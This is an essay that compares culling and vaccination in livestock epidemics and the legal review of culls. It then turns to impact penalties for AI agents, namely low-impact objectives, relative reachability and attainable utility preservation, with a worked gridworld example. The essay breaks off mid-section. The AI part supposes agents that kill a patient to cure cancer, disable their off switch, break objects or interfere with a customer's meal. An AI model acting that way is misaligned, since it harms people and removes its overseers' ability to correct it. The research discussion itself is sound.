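Two countries vaccinated against foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. Britain prepared to vaccinate that year but never did. The Dutch found their first case on 21 March. They began by killing animals on infected and neighbouring farms, but the teams could not keep up, so the government switched to vaccinating animals and killing them later, a policy known as vaccinate-to-kill.

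Uruguay found the virus on 23 April. It too began with slaughter, but stopped after about a week, when the disease was spreading fast and farmers were resisting. It vaccinated nearly all its cattle twice and left its about 12 million sheep unvaccinated. The last case was in August.

| | Netherlands | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| Infected farms | 26 | more than 2,000 |
| Animals vaccinated | nearly 200,000 | about 10 million cattle |
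| Animals killed | about 260,000 | fewer than 7,000 |
| Status recovered | September 2001, free without vaccination | May 2003, free with vaccination |

The Dutch killed about 10,000 animals for every infected farm, while Uruguay killed three or four. Dutch officials had a strong commercial reason to kill vaccinated animals. FoodNavigator's *FMD-free status for 3 European countries* (2001) reports that the international commission restored the country's FMD-free status that September, six months after the first outbreak, and that the three-month wait ran from the slaughter of the last vaccinated animal. The vaccine had already stopped the spread before that slaughter, so killing the vaccinated animals served mainly to resume exports sooner.

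Uruguay is the best evidence that vaccination can end a large epidemic with very little killing. The country depends on beef exports, and the European Union was buying its boneless beef again before the end of 2001. The Netherlands might not have done as well with the same policy. Uruguay has few pigs, which breathe out far more of the virus than cattle do, and its cattle graze at much lower densities than Dutch ones. It also kept vaccinating for more than twenty years, at a yearly cost. But with only 26 infected farms, the Netherlands could have tried the policy on a far smaller scale.

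### French ducks

France more recently tried vaccination against a different disease. Highly pathogenic bird flu caused nearly 1,400 outbreaks on French poultry farms in 2021–22 and about 400 the following season, and the authorities killed tens of millions of birds. In October 2023 the government made vaccination compulsory for ducks on all but the smallest commercial farms. Ducks were a sensible choice because they shed a lot of virus, often before they look ill. To check for infection without visible signs, vets regularly sampled live vaccinated flocks and laboratories tested birds found dead.

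In the first season there were ten outbreaks, some of them among vaccinated ducks. The fall was partly luck, because less of the virus was circulating in Europe that winter. Claire Guinat and colleagues at Toulouse's veterinary school tried to allow for this by modelling the same season without a vaccine, and estimated that vaccination had prevented between 314 and 756 outbreaks.

The United States and Canada restricted French poultry imports when the campaign began, because they feared that vaccinated birds might carry the virus unnoticed, and did not lift the restrictions until early 2025. The campaign cost about €100 million in its first year, and the state paid most of it. France had been killing millions of birds almost every winter, so vaccination was probably worth the cost. The case for vaccinating would be weaker where outbreaks are rare and exports are large.

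### Lumpy skin disease in France

Lumpy skin disease causes fever, weight loss and lumps all over the skin, and kills about one in ten of the animals it infects. There is no treatment. France had its first case on 29 June 2025, at Entrelacs in Savoie, and investigators traced the virus to an infected animal brought illegally from Italy. In October the disease spread to Occitanie, in the south-west. By 14 January 2026 France had counted 117 outbreaks on 82 farms in 11 departments. The authorities had killed about 3,500 cattle and vaccinated 1.7 million.

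French authorities combined surveillance, a ban on moving cattle within 50 kilometres of an outbreak, compulsory vaccination in the same area, and the killing of every animal in an infected "epidemiological unit", which might be one building or one pasture. Vaccination began on 18 July, less than three weeks after the first case, with doses from the European Union's vaccine bank in South Africa. The disease was soon gone from Savoie and Haute-Savoie. Leseul and de La Provôté credit the combination of fast vaccination and killing. Because the two happened together, the result does not show how much of the killing was needed.

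#### Why officials killed whole herds

Many farmers could accept losing a sick cow but not the healthy animals in its herd. In December 2025 police used tear gas against protesters in Ariège who were trying to keep vets from a herd of about 200. The Coordination Rurale, a farmers' union prominent in the protests, wanted officials to kill only infected animals and to vaccinate well beyond the restricted zones. A minority of farmers also opposed vaccination.

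Officials replied that nobody could pick out the infected animals. An animal can carry the virus for up to 28 days before it shows signs, and more than half never show any. In animals with lumps or fever, the laboratory test finds 90–100% of infections from blood samples and 95–100% from tissue samples. Samples from animals without signs contain no virus to detect, yet these animals can still infect others through flies. Removing only the cattle that test positive would therefore leave an unknown number of infected ones in the field.

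Leseul and de La Provôté also give two examples of the effects of delay. In one herd in the Jura, 60% of the animals had lesions when they were killed, eight days after the first positive test. In the Pyrénées-Orientales, after a slightly longer delay, the figure was 80%. In both cases the disease spread so quickly that waiting for each animal to fall ill before killing it would have saved few. But Leseul and de La Provôté chose these cases as warnings, so they are weaker evidence about the typical herd.

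This is a good argument against killing only the visibly sick animals on a farm whose neighbours' herds are still unprotected. It is weaker once the surrounding cattle are immune, because flies carry the virus only a few kilometres and would find few animals to infect. EFSA modelled nearly the same choice in 2016, when the disease was in the Balkans. If farmers vaccinated 95% of herds with a vaccine that was 75% effective, killing only the sick animals gave about the same chance of eradication as killing whole herds. With no vaccination, or with a much less effective vaccine, killing whole herds did better. So the protesters' proposal was probably too risky in the first weeks in each district and more defensible later. France killed whole herds throughout, even where the cases were among vaccinated animals.

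Leseul and de La Provôté try to put the cull in proportion by pointing out that French abattoirs kill 11,000 cattle every day. The comparison is fair for the national herd, but less helpful to a farmer who has spent decades breeding one herd and loses all of it in a morning.

#### Abroad, and the price of vaccinating everywhere

Japan chose partial culling. In January 2026 Leseul and de La Provôté thought it was too early to judge the results, which would take at least one full insect season of close surveillance. They added that reinfection is less likely in Japan because it is a group of islands. In the Balkans, partial culling required five more years of vaccination and surveillance after the last outbreaks. Greece had vaccinated unevenly in 2015, and the disease returned the next spring and spread to Bulgaria and Albania. Mass vaccination then brought it under control, and by 2017 it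 persisted in Albania only where vaccination had run into difficulties. This evidence supports vaccination more clearly than it supports killing whole herds.

The union's other demand, to vaccinate far more widely, would have been expensive in a different way. A vaccinated country cannot easily see whether the virus is still there, because infected animals may show no signs and the antibody test is no help. France would also have had to wait 14 months after deciding to stop vaccinating before it could be free again. Until then, exporters in vaccinated areas face a series of conditions:

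- Every animal in the herd of origin must have had its vaccine at least 28 days earlier.
- There must have been no outbreak within 20 kilometres in the previous 90 days.
- All cattle within 50 kilometres must have had the vaccine more than 60 days earlier.
- The importing country must agree, and can add conditions of its own.

France fattens only about 40% of its weaned beef calves at home and sells most of the rest to Italy and Spain. Both countries had agreed to take cattle from some vaccinated areas by January, but Morocco had suspended imports altogether. Every exporter would have borne the cost of wider vaccination, while 82 farms bore the cost of culling. This helps explain why the union and the government disagreed about which policy was harsher.

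#### The farmer who refused the vaccine

The state may also force an owner to vaccinate. Tribunal administratif de Toulouse's *Ordonnance du 16 avril 2026* (2026) concerns an organic beef farmer in Ariège who had refused to vaccinate her herd. On 10 April the prefect ordered vets to do it, starting on the 17th. The farmer asked the court to stop them, arguing that the injection was irreversible, that there was no immediate danger, and that vaccination would harm her business, which was built on the animals' natural immunity. She also said the state should have studied the economic and environmental effects first, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the measure was proportionate, meaning suited to its aim, necessary, and not too harmful for its benefit.

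The judge heard the case on the 16th and rejected it the same day. He held that no law required such a study. The disease had reappeared on 28 February in Spain, close to the border, and summer would bring back the insects. Nobody had seriously disputed that vaccination protected the department's cattle as a whole, and nothing showed that it would damage this herd, its value or its organic label. He therefore found that the order was not disproportionate.

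This was an easier case for the state than a cull would have been. Of a million doses given by mid-December, only 46 had led to reports of side effects, mostly swelling at the injection site. The procedure also allowed the farmer to win only if the order was a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a basic freedom. The judge did not consider whether a milder measure, such as isolating the herd, would have been enough. So the ruling is good evidence that French courts will let the state insist on vaccination when the threat is near, but it doesn't settle whether killing a vaccinated herd would pass the same test.

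### Cyprus in 2026

Cyprus has used both policies at once. Foot-and-mouth disease appeared in the Turkish-controlled north in December 2025, and vets confirmed it on three farms near Larnaca, in the south, on 20 February 2026. Farmers asked why officials had done nothing in December. A veterinary services officer answered that a country free of the disease does not vaccinate, according to Kiprinform's *European Commission experts to visit Cyprus as culling begins*. The south lost its disease-free status on 21 February.

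The two sides of Cyprus had different policies at first. Defra's *Foot and Mouth Disease FMD in Cyprus* (2026) reports that in the north, vaccination began with 250,000 doses from Türkiye, and the European Commission recommended vaccinating animals on infected farms that were waiting for a slaughter team. In the south, officials began killing at once and expected to kill 13,000 animals within days, while 529,000 doses of vaccine were on their way. By 11 June they had found the disease on 121 farms and had given second doses to 84% of cattle, 78% of sheep and 41% of pigs, according to Kiprinform's *Foot-and-mouth disease cases rise to 121 livestock units after new Mammari detection* (2026).

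By then the teams had killed the animals they meant to kill, except for some fat-tailed sheep and red cattle, two traditional Cypriot breeds. European rules allow exceptions for rare breeds. The exception was based on the animals' value, as it was for the pedigree herds Britain spared in 1922, not on a lower risk of infection.

In early August a senior vet said the outbreak was under control. But island-wide sampling in July had found infection on five more farms, and in October the government announced that it would kill the animals there. Cyprus Mail's *3,000 animals to be culled after FMD cases went unrecorded* (2026) reports that the director of the veterinary services spoke of about 3,000 cases. A day later Andreas Gregoriou, the agriculture ministry's director general, spoke of about 2,000 animals, apparently on the same five farms. He said that there was no resurgence, that officials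 had consulted the Commission, and that killing was "a necessary evil" when cases were found, according to SigmaLive's *Δεν υπάρχει αναζωπύρωση του αφθώδους πυρετού* (2026).

The October cull is hard to justify by the need for speed. The animals had lived for three months after the tests, in a largely vaccinated population, and the ministry itself said the disease had not flared up again. Two other reasons are more plausible. Cyprus will eventually have to show that the virus is gone, and keeping herds with known infection would make that harder. Farmers also wanted to restock, which is risky if any infection remains nearby. Still, the benefit was some way off. Officials did not expect to recover disease-free status soon, according to Politis' *Αφθώδης πυρετός* (2026), and the government had approved money for vaccines through 2027. Disease-free status without vaccination requires a waiting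 period after the last dose, however quickly a country culls its infected herds.

By 3 November the official count was 126 infected farms and 80,947 animals killed: 53,403 sheep and goats, 3,061 cattle and 24,483 pigs. According to Politis, these were 11.9% of the island's adult sheep and goats, 3.5% of its cattle and about 7.8% of its pigs. Culling was still under way, so the final total may be higher. Vaccinators had covered about 97% of cattle, sheep and goat farms and were giving the first boosters.

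The number of infected farms rose by only five after 11 June, as expected if the vaccine was working. But officials had also killed the infected herds and restricted movements, and summer heat shortens the virus's survival outdoors, so the Cypriot figures cannot separate the vaccine's effect from these other causes. They show that a government can vaccinate nearly everywhere and keep most of its animals while still killing those on infected farms.

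The first replacement animals, 28 sheep and goats, arrived at a farm in Pachna on 10 November. Mousas (2026), in *Κτηνοτροφία*, describes the restocking plan, which requires a farm to stand empty for at least 21 days after disinfection. Farmers then bring in a few young animals, preferably between three and five months old, and place them in every part of the farm. These animals are unvaccinated so that they will reveal any remaining virus.

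## The case for testing each cull in law

The arguments for slaughter and for vaccination are mostly about which policy ends an epidemic at the lowest cost. On a third view, which starts from the owner of the animals, ending an epidemic is never enough on its own to justify a cull. The authority must also have the legal power to kill those particular animals, show that killing them is necessary, and keep the harm in proportion to the benefit.

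Officials have more reason to kill too many animals than too few, because the veterinary service gets the blame if the disease spreads, while owners bear much of the loss from a needless cull. Killing is also irreversible, so a court can order the state to pay for a herd it killed by mistake but cannot give the herd back. If officials have to justify a cull to someone independent, preferably before the killing, they are more likely to notice that a milder measure would be enough.

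### What a judge checks

Proportionality is a general principle of European Union law, and judges apply it in steps. Suppose officials want to kill a healthy herd next to an infected farm.

1. The aim must be legitimate. Ending an epidemic is.
2. The measure must suit the aim, so killing the herd has to help stop the disease.
3. The measure must be necessary. If several measures would work, officials have to choose the least burdensome, so the cull fails if vaccinating the herd would protect the neighbours equally well.
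4. The harm must not be out of proportion to the benefit, even if nothing milder would work.

The third step is close to Krakovna's definition of a side effect as a disruption that the objective did not require. The fourth step goes further because it can rule out harm that is necessary but too great.

Much depends on how strictly judges apply these steps. The European Court of Justice's review was very lenient in the *Jippes* case (2001). Ms Jippes kept four sheep and two goats as a hobby in the Dutch province of Drenthe, outside the area where the European Commission allowed vaccination against foot-and-mouth disease. In April 2001 she and two branches of an animal protection society asked the agriculture minister to exempt her animals from the vaccination ban. They offered to have the animals tested first, registered and kept where they were. They did not get the exemption, and a Dutch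 court asked the European judges whether the ban itself was valid.

The applicants argued that European law contained a general principle against making animals suffer unnecessarily. They said the ban on vaccination served only to keep livestock farming profitable, and that vaccination was a less drastic way to control the disease. The Commission, the Council and several governments replied that vaccinated animals could carry the virus unnoticed. They added that routine vaccination would mean injecting 300 million animals twice a year, and that exporters would lose markets.

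The Court upheld the ban on 12 July. It found no general principle of animal welfare in the treaties, although lawmakers had to take welfare fully into account. It also set out the proportionality test, which includes a duty to choose the least onerous measure. But the treaties gave the Council wide discretion over farm policy, so the Court would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The ban did not have to be the best policy, and it would not become unlawful just because it later turned out badly. The judges accepted the Council's reliance on a 1989 study that weighed the costs and benefits of the options. They conceded that the effect on individual owners might be regrettable, but held that the Council had to consider the health of all livestock.

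This standard greatly weakens the third step, because a judge who looks only for manifest error does not compare the measure closely with a milder one. The Court accepted, for example, that nobody could tell vaccinated animals from infected ones. Yet by the end of 2003 both the international code and the Union had relaxed their rules on emergency vaccination. The judges may still have been right to defer, since they were badly placed to settle a dispute among virologists, but their ruling is weak evidence that the ban was necessary.

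### The power to kill

Whether officials have the power to kill depends on the wording of a statute, and a lawyer can often check it without any epidemiology.

In 2001 the British government relied on the Animal Health Act 1981, which allowed it to kill animals with foot-and-mouth disease, suspected cases, animals that had been in contact with the disease, and any that appeared to the minister "to have been in any way exposed to the infection". The power to kill exposed animals was the legal basis for the contiguous cull, in which teams killed susceptible animals on farms bordering an infected one. In much of Scotland and part of Cumbria, officials also killed animals on farms up to three kilometres away.

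Campbell and Lee (2003), in *The Power to Panic*, argue that the government had no power to do this. On their reading, an animal has been exposed only if there is some reason to think the virus reached it, and being inside a circle drawn on a map is not such a reason. Lord Whitty, a junior minister, defended the cull in a debate (Hansard, 2002). He said the Act left the minister to judge whether an animal had been exposed, and that vets and modellers had advised ministers to presume exposure on nearby farms because about 80% of infections were local.

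Campbell and Lee treat the contiguous cull and the three-kilometre cull as one, which makes their case look stronger than it is for the contiguous cull, on farms that shared a fence with an infected farm. Lord Whitty put the contiguous cull at 1.2 million animals. The legal doubt is greater for the three-kilometre cull. Lord Monro, who lost his own sheep to that cull, said it accounted for 77% of the 650,000 animals killed in Scotland.

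The courts never fully settled whether the contiguous cull was lawful. In April 2001 a Scottish judge allowed the killing of a hill flock at Westerhall in Dumfriesshire. In England the ministry asked the High Court for four injunctions to enforce slaughter and got two, according to Hansard (2001). Its best-known defeat, in June 2001, concerned Rosemary Upton's pet sheep and a pig called Grunty. Critics in the Lords said that this ruling undermined the whole contiguous cull. Lord Whitty answered that the case concerned direct contact with infection and that the judge had called the wider policy reasonable. Even Campbell and Lee agree that it was not really a contiguous-cull case, but they say that the other defeat was one and that the ministry withdrew from eleven more cases. Those withdrawals may suggest that the ministry doubted its powers, although by the summer the epidemic was fading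 and it had less need to fight on.

Parliament removed the doubt in 2002 with a new Animal Health Act, which let the government kill "any animals the Secretary of State thinks should be slaughtered" to prevent the spread of foot-and-mouth disease, whether or not anyone suspected the animals had been exposed. The government said in its consultation paper that this power covered more circumstances than the old law. Campbell and Lee slightly overstate the point when they treat the change as an admission that the cull had been illegal, because governments also legislate to settle disputes they expect to win. In return, the House of Lords obtained a requirement that ministers consider vaccination, but ministers could still decide against it.

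#### Denmark's mink

Denmark was the world's leading exporter of mink fur, with 15 to 17 million animals, when the coronavirus spread through its mink farms in 2020. Mutated strains appeared in the mink and in people living nearby. The Statens Serum Institut, the national institute for infectious diseases, found that some of these strains were less sensitive to antibodies, and warned that a future vaccine might work less well or, at worst, not at all.

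*Retlig vurdering af spørgsmålet om statsminister Mette Frederiksens ansvar i Minksagen* (Jensen, Rytter and Vestergaard, 2022), a legal opinion by three law professors, describes an online meeting of senior ministers that the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, chaired on the evening of 3 November. The papers for the meeting dealt only with infected herds and herds in safety zones around them. Not everyone had read all the papers, but Frederiksen went ahead because speed was decisive. The ministers decided to kill every mink in the country, including the breeding stock. The law did not allow this outside the safety zones, but nobody at the meeting discussed whether the decision was legal.

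Frederiksen announced the decision the next afternoon. The government also promised farmers a bonus it had no authority to pay for killing their animals quickly. That same day, officials at the veterinary agency confirmed among themselves that the government had no legal power to kill all mink. The responsible minister, Mogens Jensen, learned of this on 5 November, according to The Local's *What did Danish mink inquiry conclude and what happens next?* (2022). But on the 6th the agency wrote to farmers that all mink had to be killed, and on the 7th Jensen took part in another misleading press conference. Frederiksen heard about the problem on the evening of the 8th, the day it reached the media.

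The government introduced a bill on 10 November but could not get enough votes to rush it through. Parliament passed it on 21 December, nearly seven weeks after the announcement, and Jensen had resigned by then.

A commission set up by parliament reported in June 2022. As Jensen and colleagues recount, it called the announcement "grossly misleading" and the instruction to the police and the veterinary agency clearly unlawful and legally void. It found that Frederiksen had not known that the legal basis was missing, but that Mogens Jensen should have realised by 5 November that his statements and hers were wrong. It found that ten officials should be held accountable for their part, and it especially criticised Barbara Bertelsen, the head of the prime minister's department, who as a lawyer should have questioned the order.

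Frederiksen and Jensen both received official reprimands. Many law professors saw no basis in the report for convicting Frederiksen in an impeachment court, though one leaned towards a conviction for gross negligence. Frederiksen apologised to the breeders but stood by the decision to kill the mink, according to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022).

The commission was not asked to judge whether public health required killing all the mink, so its findings concern only legal power and honesty. Checking whether the government had the power to order the cull would have taken hours, because people in the responsible ministry already knew the answer. Acting on that answer would have been harder, because while parliament debated the bill, teams could lawfully have killed only infected herds and those in the safety zones. The rest would have lived for up to seven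 more weeks, with whatever risk that carried. But parliament could have considered, before the animals were dead, whether a whole industry had to close.

### Judging one animal or one flock

Judges may look more closely at a cull when it affects a human right. In April 2007 Shambo, a bullock at a Hindu temple in west Wales, tested positive for the bacterium that causes bovine tuberculosis. The Welsh minister for rural development decided to have him slaughtered. The temple's community held all life sacred and revered Shambo in particular. They kept him apart from other cattle and argued that killing him would violate their freedom of religion under the European Convention on Human Rights.

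The first judge quashed the decision on 16 July. According to the summary in *Suryananda, Regina (on the Application of) v The Welsh Ministers*, he held that the killing would be a gross interference with religious freedom, so the government had to show a pressing social need. He also held that it had taken too little account of the community's beliefs. He added that the government might still reach the same decision if it decided properly.

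A week later the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Gau and Arlow (2007) explain in *R (on the application of Swami Surayanda) v The Welsh Ministers* that the judges assessed for themselves whether the slaughter was proportionate. They considered the spread of the disease in south-west Wales, the lack of a treatment and the importance of farming to the economy. They rejected isolation because only a post-mortem could confirm the disease, secure facilities were hard to provide, and testing and slaughter had worked elsewhere in the European Union. The minister did not have to describe the religious harm in more detail, because she had already assumed it would be grave.

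The first court looked mainly at how the minister had reached her decision, and the appeal court looked mainly at whether the decision was justified. The second approach is in principle more demanding, because judges weigh the competing considerations themselves. But on public health the appeal judges preferred the evidence of the chief veterinary officer and other official experts, so the government's own vets largely decided whether isolation would be enough. Officials had Shambo killed within days, and the post-mortem found lesions typical of tuberculosis. Two more of the temple's animals tested positive and were killed in August, though according to the temple neither had the disease.

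#### The ostriches

Canadian courts considered the case of a flock that its owners said had recovered. Universal Ostrich Farms kept about 450 ostriches in outdoor pens around a pond in British Columbia. In December 2024 many wild ducks landed there, and over the next three weeks 25 to 30 ostriches died. The owners did not notify a vet from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, but someone else called anonymously. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025) records that two carcasses tested positive for bird flu on 31 December. An inspector ordered the disposal of the whole flock 41 minutes later.

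The inspector could act that quickly because the agency had a fixed policy. Under Canadian law the minister "may" order the disposal of infected or suspected animals and of those that have been close to them. Since 2004 the agency had used this discretion to stamp out bird flu. After a positive test, it ordered the killing of every susceptible bird in the same epidemiological unit, the group with the same likelihood of exposure. A committee could exempt birds in a separate unit if they met certain criteria, but on 10 January it refused to exempt any of the ostriches. The agency gave evidence that ostriches can spread the virus without looking ill, and that other countries might stop buying Canadian poultry if it departed from the policy.

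The Federal Court found the policy reasonable in view of the science and the importance of trade. It also rejected the argument that the agency had unlawfully given up its discretion by adopting a fixed rule, because the exemption process let it consider individual cases. The Scottish judge in the Westerhall case had reasoned similarly that the policy must be flexible enough to allow a proportionate response, and that the owner had had a chance to argue for an exception. So a fixed rule for killing can survive in court if owners can ask for an exemption, even a narrow one.

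The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the farm's appeal on 21 August 2025. Some Canadian judges had reviewed policies only for faults such as bad faith, according to the blog Administrative Law Matters, but the appeal judges considered whether the stamping-out policy was reasonable and found that it was. They would not admit the owners' evidence that the flock was healthy. The owners said the last death was on 15 January. The judges said their task was to review the agency's decisions as of the time it made them, and that the owners could ask the agency to look again. The agency had already refused in January to do more tests.

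In September the Supreme Court issued an interim order while it considered whether to hear the case. On 6 November it declined to hear it, and the agency then killed the birds, more than ten months after the original notice. Canadian Lawyer reports that in one ruling the judges accepted that the cull would cause the farm irreparable harm, but refused to delay it because of the risk to public health and exports.

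If the ostriches were still spreading the virus, the courts' delay had left a source of infection for most of a year beside a pond that wild ducks visited. If they were not, the reason for killing them had become much weaker, and no court would look at the evidence. Limiting judges to the facts on the day of the order makes sense when the killing follows within days. After courts have held up a cull for months, they could at least require a new test.

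### When the diagnosis is in dispute

All these procedures assume that the court knows which disease is involved. In Russia in 2026, the diagnosis was in doubt. Meduza's *Russia has seen another mass livestock cull over a disputed diagnosis* (2026) reports that in September officials began seizing animals in villages in the Irkutsk region because of lumpy skin disease. They killed 14 cows and five pigs, according to a local outlet. Lumpy skin disease affects cattle, so the killing of the pigs is hard to explain. A veterinary epidemiologist in St Petersburg thought the symptoms might indicate foot-and-mouth disease. Some farmers refused compensation and said their animals were healthy, and others complained that officials planned to kill animals without confirmed diagnoses.

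They had reason to be suspicious. Earlier in the year, officials in the Novosibirsk region had seized livestock, citing pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease, but it later emerged that the real reason was foot-and-mouth. Russian rules do not require killing animals infected with pasteurellosis or lumpy skin disease.

Much of the Irkutsk account comes from local Telegram channels, and the official diagnosis there may be correct. But in Novosibirsk the false diagnosis made every step of a legal test meaningless. An owner could have shown that pasteurellosis did not call for slaughter without addressing the actual reason for it. The killing may even have been easier to justify under the real diagnosis, which neighbouring farmers also needed to know to protect their herds. In the Canadian case, by contrast, the owners and judges had the laboratory results and could argue about what followed from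 them. Officials who want to cull quickly can still give the owner a copy of the test result and, if there is no time to wait for a second test, keep a sample for another laboratory.

### Whether review comes too late

Court review saved very few animals in these cases. Lord Monro's vet came to inspect his sheep on Easter Saturday in 2001, and the flock was dead on Sunday. When the ministry sought an injunction against a farmer named Winslade that May, his barrister had only a few hours to prepare. The Dutch had killed the last of their vaccinated animals by the time the European judges decided the Jippes case.

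Judges are also reluctant to second-guess policy. UK Human Rights Blog's *All about killing badgers* (2012) points out that people who challenge a cull often believe its science is wrong but have to argue narrow legal points, because judicial review examines whether a decision was lawful and usually not whether it was scientifically coherent. Blake (2025), in *The legal inevitability of the ostrich cull*, says the farm's defeat was inevitable for much the same reason.

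Legal challenges and inquiries can influence the next rule even when they come too late for the herd in question. Danish officials, for example, now have a strong personal reason to check the law before they announce a cull. But in both Britain and Denmark, the main legal response to a doubtful or missing power was to create one, so the next government can lawfully kill more animals than the last. Courts do not deserve the credit for every improvement either. The British ministry stopped automatically killing cattle on neighbouring farms on 25 April 2001, eight weeks before the Upton ruling, according to the chronology in Private Eye's *not the foot and mouth*.

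Faster review was possible outside the courts. Owners challenged 584 slaughter decisions in 2001, according to figures in Hansard (2002), and local veterinary managers dealt with all but four of them. Of the 534 appeals against contiguous culls, 336 succeeded, or 63%. Owners with a good case were probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistaken orders overall may have been lower. Still, the figure suggests that a vet who looks at the particular farm will often reach a different conclusion from someone applying a general rule. Sparing a herd also carries a risk. The one neighbouring farm that won in court later became infected. The local managers worked for the department that had ordered the killing. An independent vet who had to decide within a day would be a better judge and would hardly slow the cull.

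## The case for penalising an AI system's impact

A vet who visits a farm can see that its cattle live in a closed barn far from the road, even if no rule mentions barns. A software agent that makes thousands of small decisions cannot wait for a person to check each one. Some researchers have therefore tried to build restraint into the agent's objective by subtracting a penalty for changing the world.

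The alternative to penalising impact is to list everything the agent should leave alone. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the example of a powerful agent that is told to cure a patient's cancer and could do so by killing the patient. Its designers forbid killing, then have to rule out imprisonment and the loss of free will, and the list gets longer as the agent becomes more powerful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the designers have specified the reward in astronomical detail.

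Designers who penalise change in general don't have to list every side effect they want to avoid. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to be bad than good. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) treat this as the assumption behind the whole approach. The penalty also protects the designers' chance to correct a mistake. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagine a factory robot with faulty instructions. The designers can rewrite the instructions if the robot goes to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if it has already broken expensive equipment.

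### Defining low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

The agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R is the penalty for impact (not the reproduction number of an epidemic), and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The score has an upper limit but the penalty has none, so that doing the task a little better cannot outweigh unlimited impact.

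To measure R, they compare the world in which someone switches the agent on, called X, with the world in which nobody ever does, called ¬X. In full detail these worlds always differ, because any action moves some atoms. So they describe each world by a long list of rough measurements, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions is

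R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

V<sub>w</sub> is the list of measured values in a possible world w, and P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) is the probability of getting exactly those values if the agent is on. R is the most that switching on the agent changes the probability of any such list. If some list has a 1% chance without the agent and a 31% chance with it, R is at least 0.3.

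The measurements can be unimportant in themselves, because an agent that took over the world would find it very hard to leave all of them undisturbed. This means nobody has to define harm. But Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and it is hard to see how anyone would compute R for a real agent. Later researchers used a more manageable measure, the number of options that remain after the agent has acted.

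### Counting the options an action destroys

An obvious test is whether the agent can still return to where it started. It has a serious flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues point out. Any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one egg pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred vases. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how much has become impossible:

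d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state it is compared with, and N is the number of possible states. The sum is over every possible state x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent could get from s to x and 0 if it could not. In another version it is γ<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1, so the agent is also penalised for making a state harder to reach. The max(…, 0) means that the agent gets no credit for opening new options. At each step the agent gets its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

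Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but should remain able to pursue. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the highest total the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then worked only towards that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

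r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where r is the task reward, λ is the weight, and scale(s) is the sum of all the Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the designers wrote the auxiliary goals.

The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability is penalised as much as a loss. Penalising gains matters when, for example, an agent's owners are about to switch it off. Disabling the switch would make the agent better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

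#### A room with six squares

Suppose a room has two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, losing one point per step until it arrives. A vase stands in the top middle square and breaks if the robot enters. The direct path takes two steps and the path around the vase takes four.

For relative reachability, a state is the robot's position together with the vase's condition. The robot can stand in five squares while the vase is whole and in all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. The robot can reach all 11 while the vase is whole, but only six after breaking it. The penalty is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, for the direct path and zero for the detour.

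For AUP, take two auxiliary goals. One pays a point for every step at which the vase is whole, and the other pays a point for every step the robot spends in the bottom left square. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. If the robot waits one step at the start, it can still earn 10 on the first goal and 8.1 on the second. If it walks into the vase, it can earn only 1 and 7.29. The penalty is 9 + 0.81 = 9.81, which divided by a scale of 18.1 gives 0.54. If the robot steps down instead, the first total stays at 10 and the second rises to 9, so the penalty is 0.9/18.1, or 0.05. Adding the remaining steps, and giving both penalties a weight of 5, produces these scores:

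| | Direct path | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −2 | −4 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.45 | 0 |
| Score with β = 5 | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| AUP penalty | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Score with λ = 5 | −5.2 | −4.9 |

Under both measures the robot goes around. With a weight of 1 it would break the vase under both.

The choice of auxiliary goals matters too. With only the bottom-left goal, the penalty would be 0.2 for the direct path and 0.4 for the detour, because AUP penalises ordinary movement and the detour is longer. The penalty would then favour the direct path, which breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues found that they did not need to pick goals by hand. They generated goals by assigning a random value to every state, and five such goals were enough to prevent the damage in their test. A random goal almost always gives different values to a whole vase and a broken one, so it is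 sensitive to the vase even if the designers never considered vases.

### Compared with what?

Every one of these penalties needs a baseline, and each of the three usual choices gives the agent a reason to do something strange.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish away, which they call interference.

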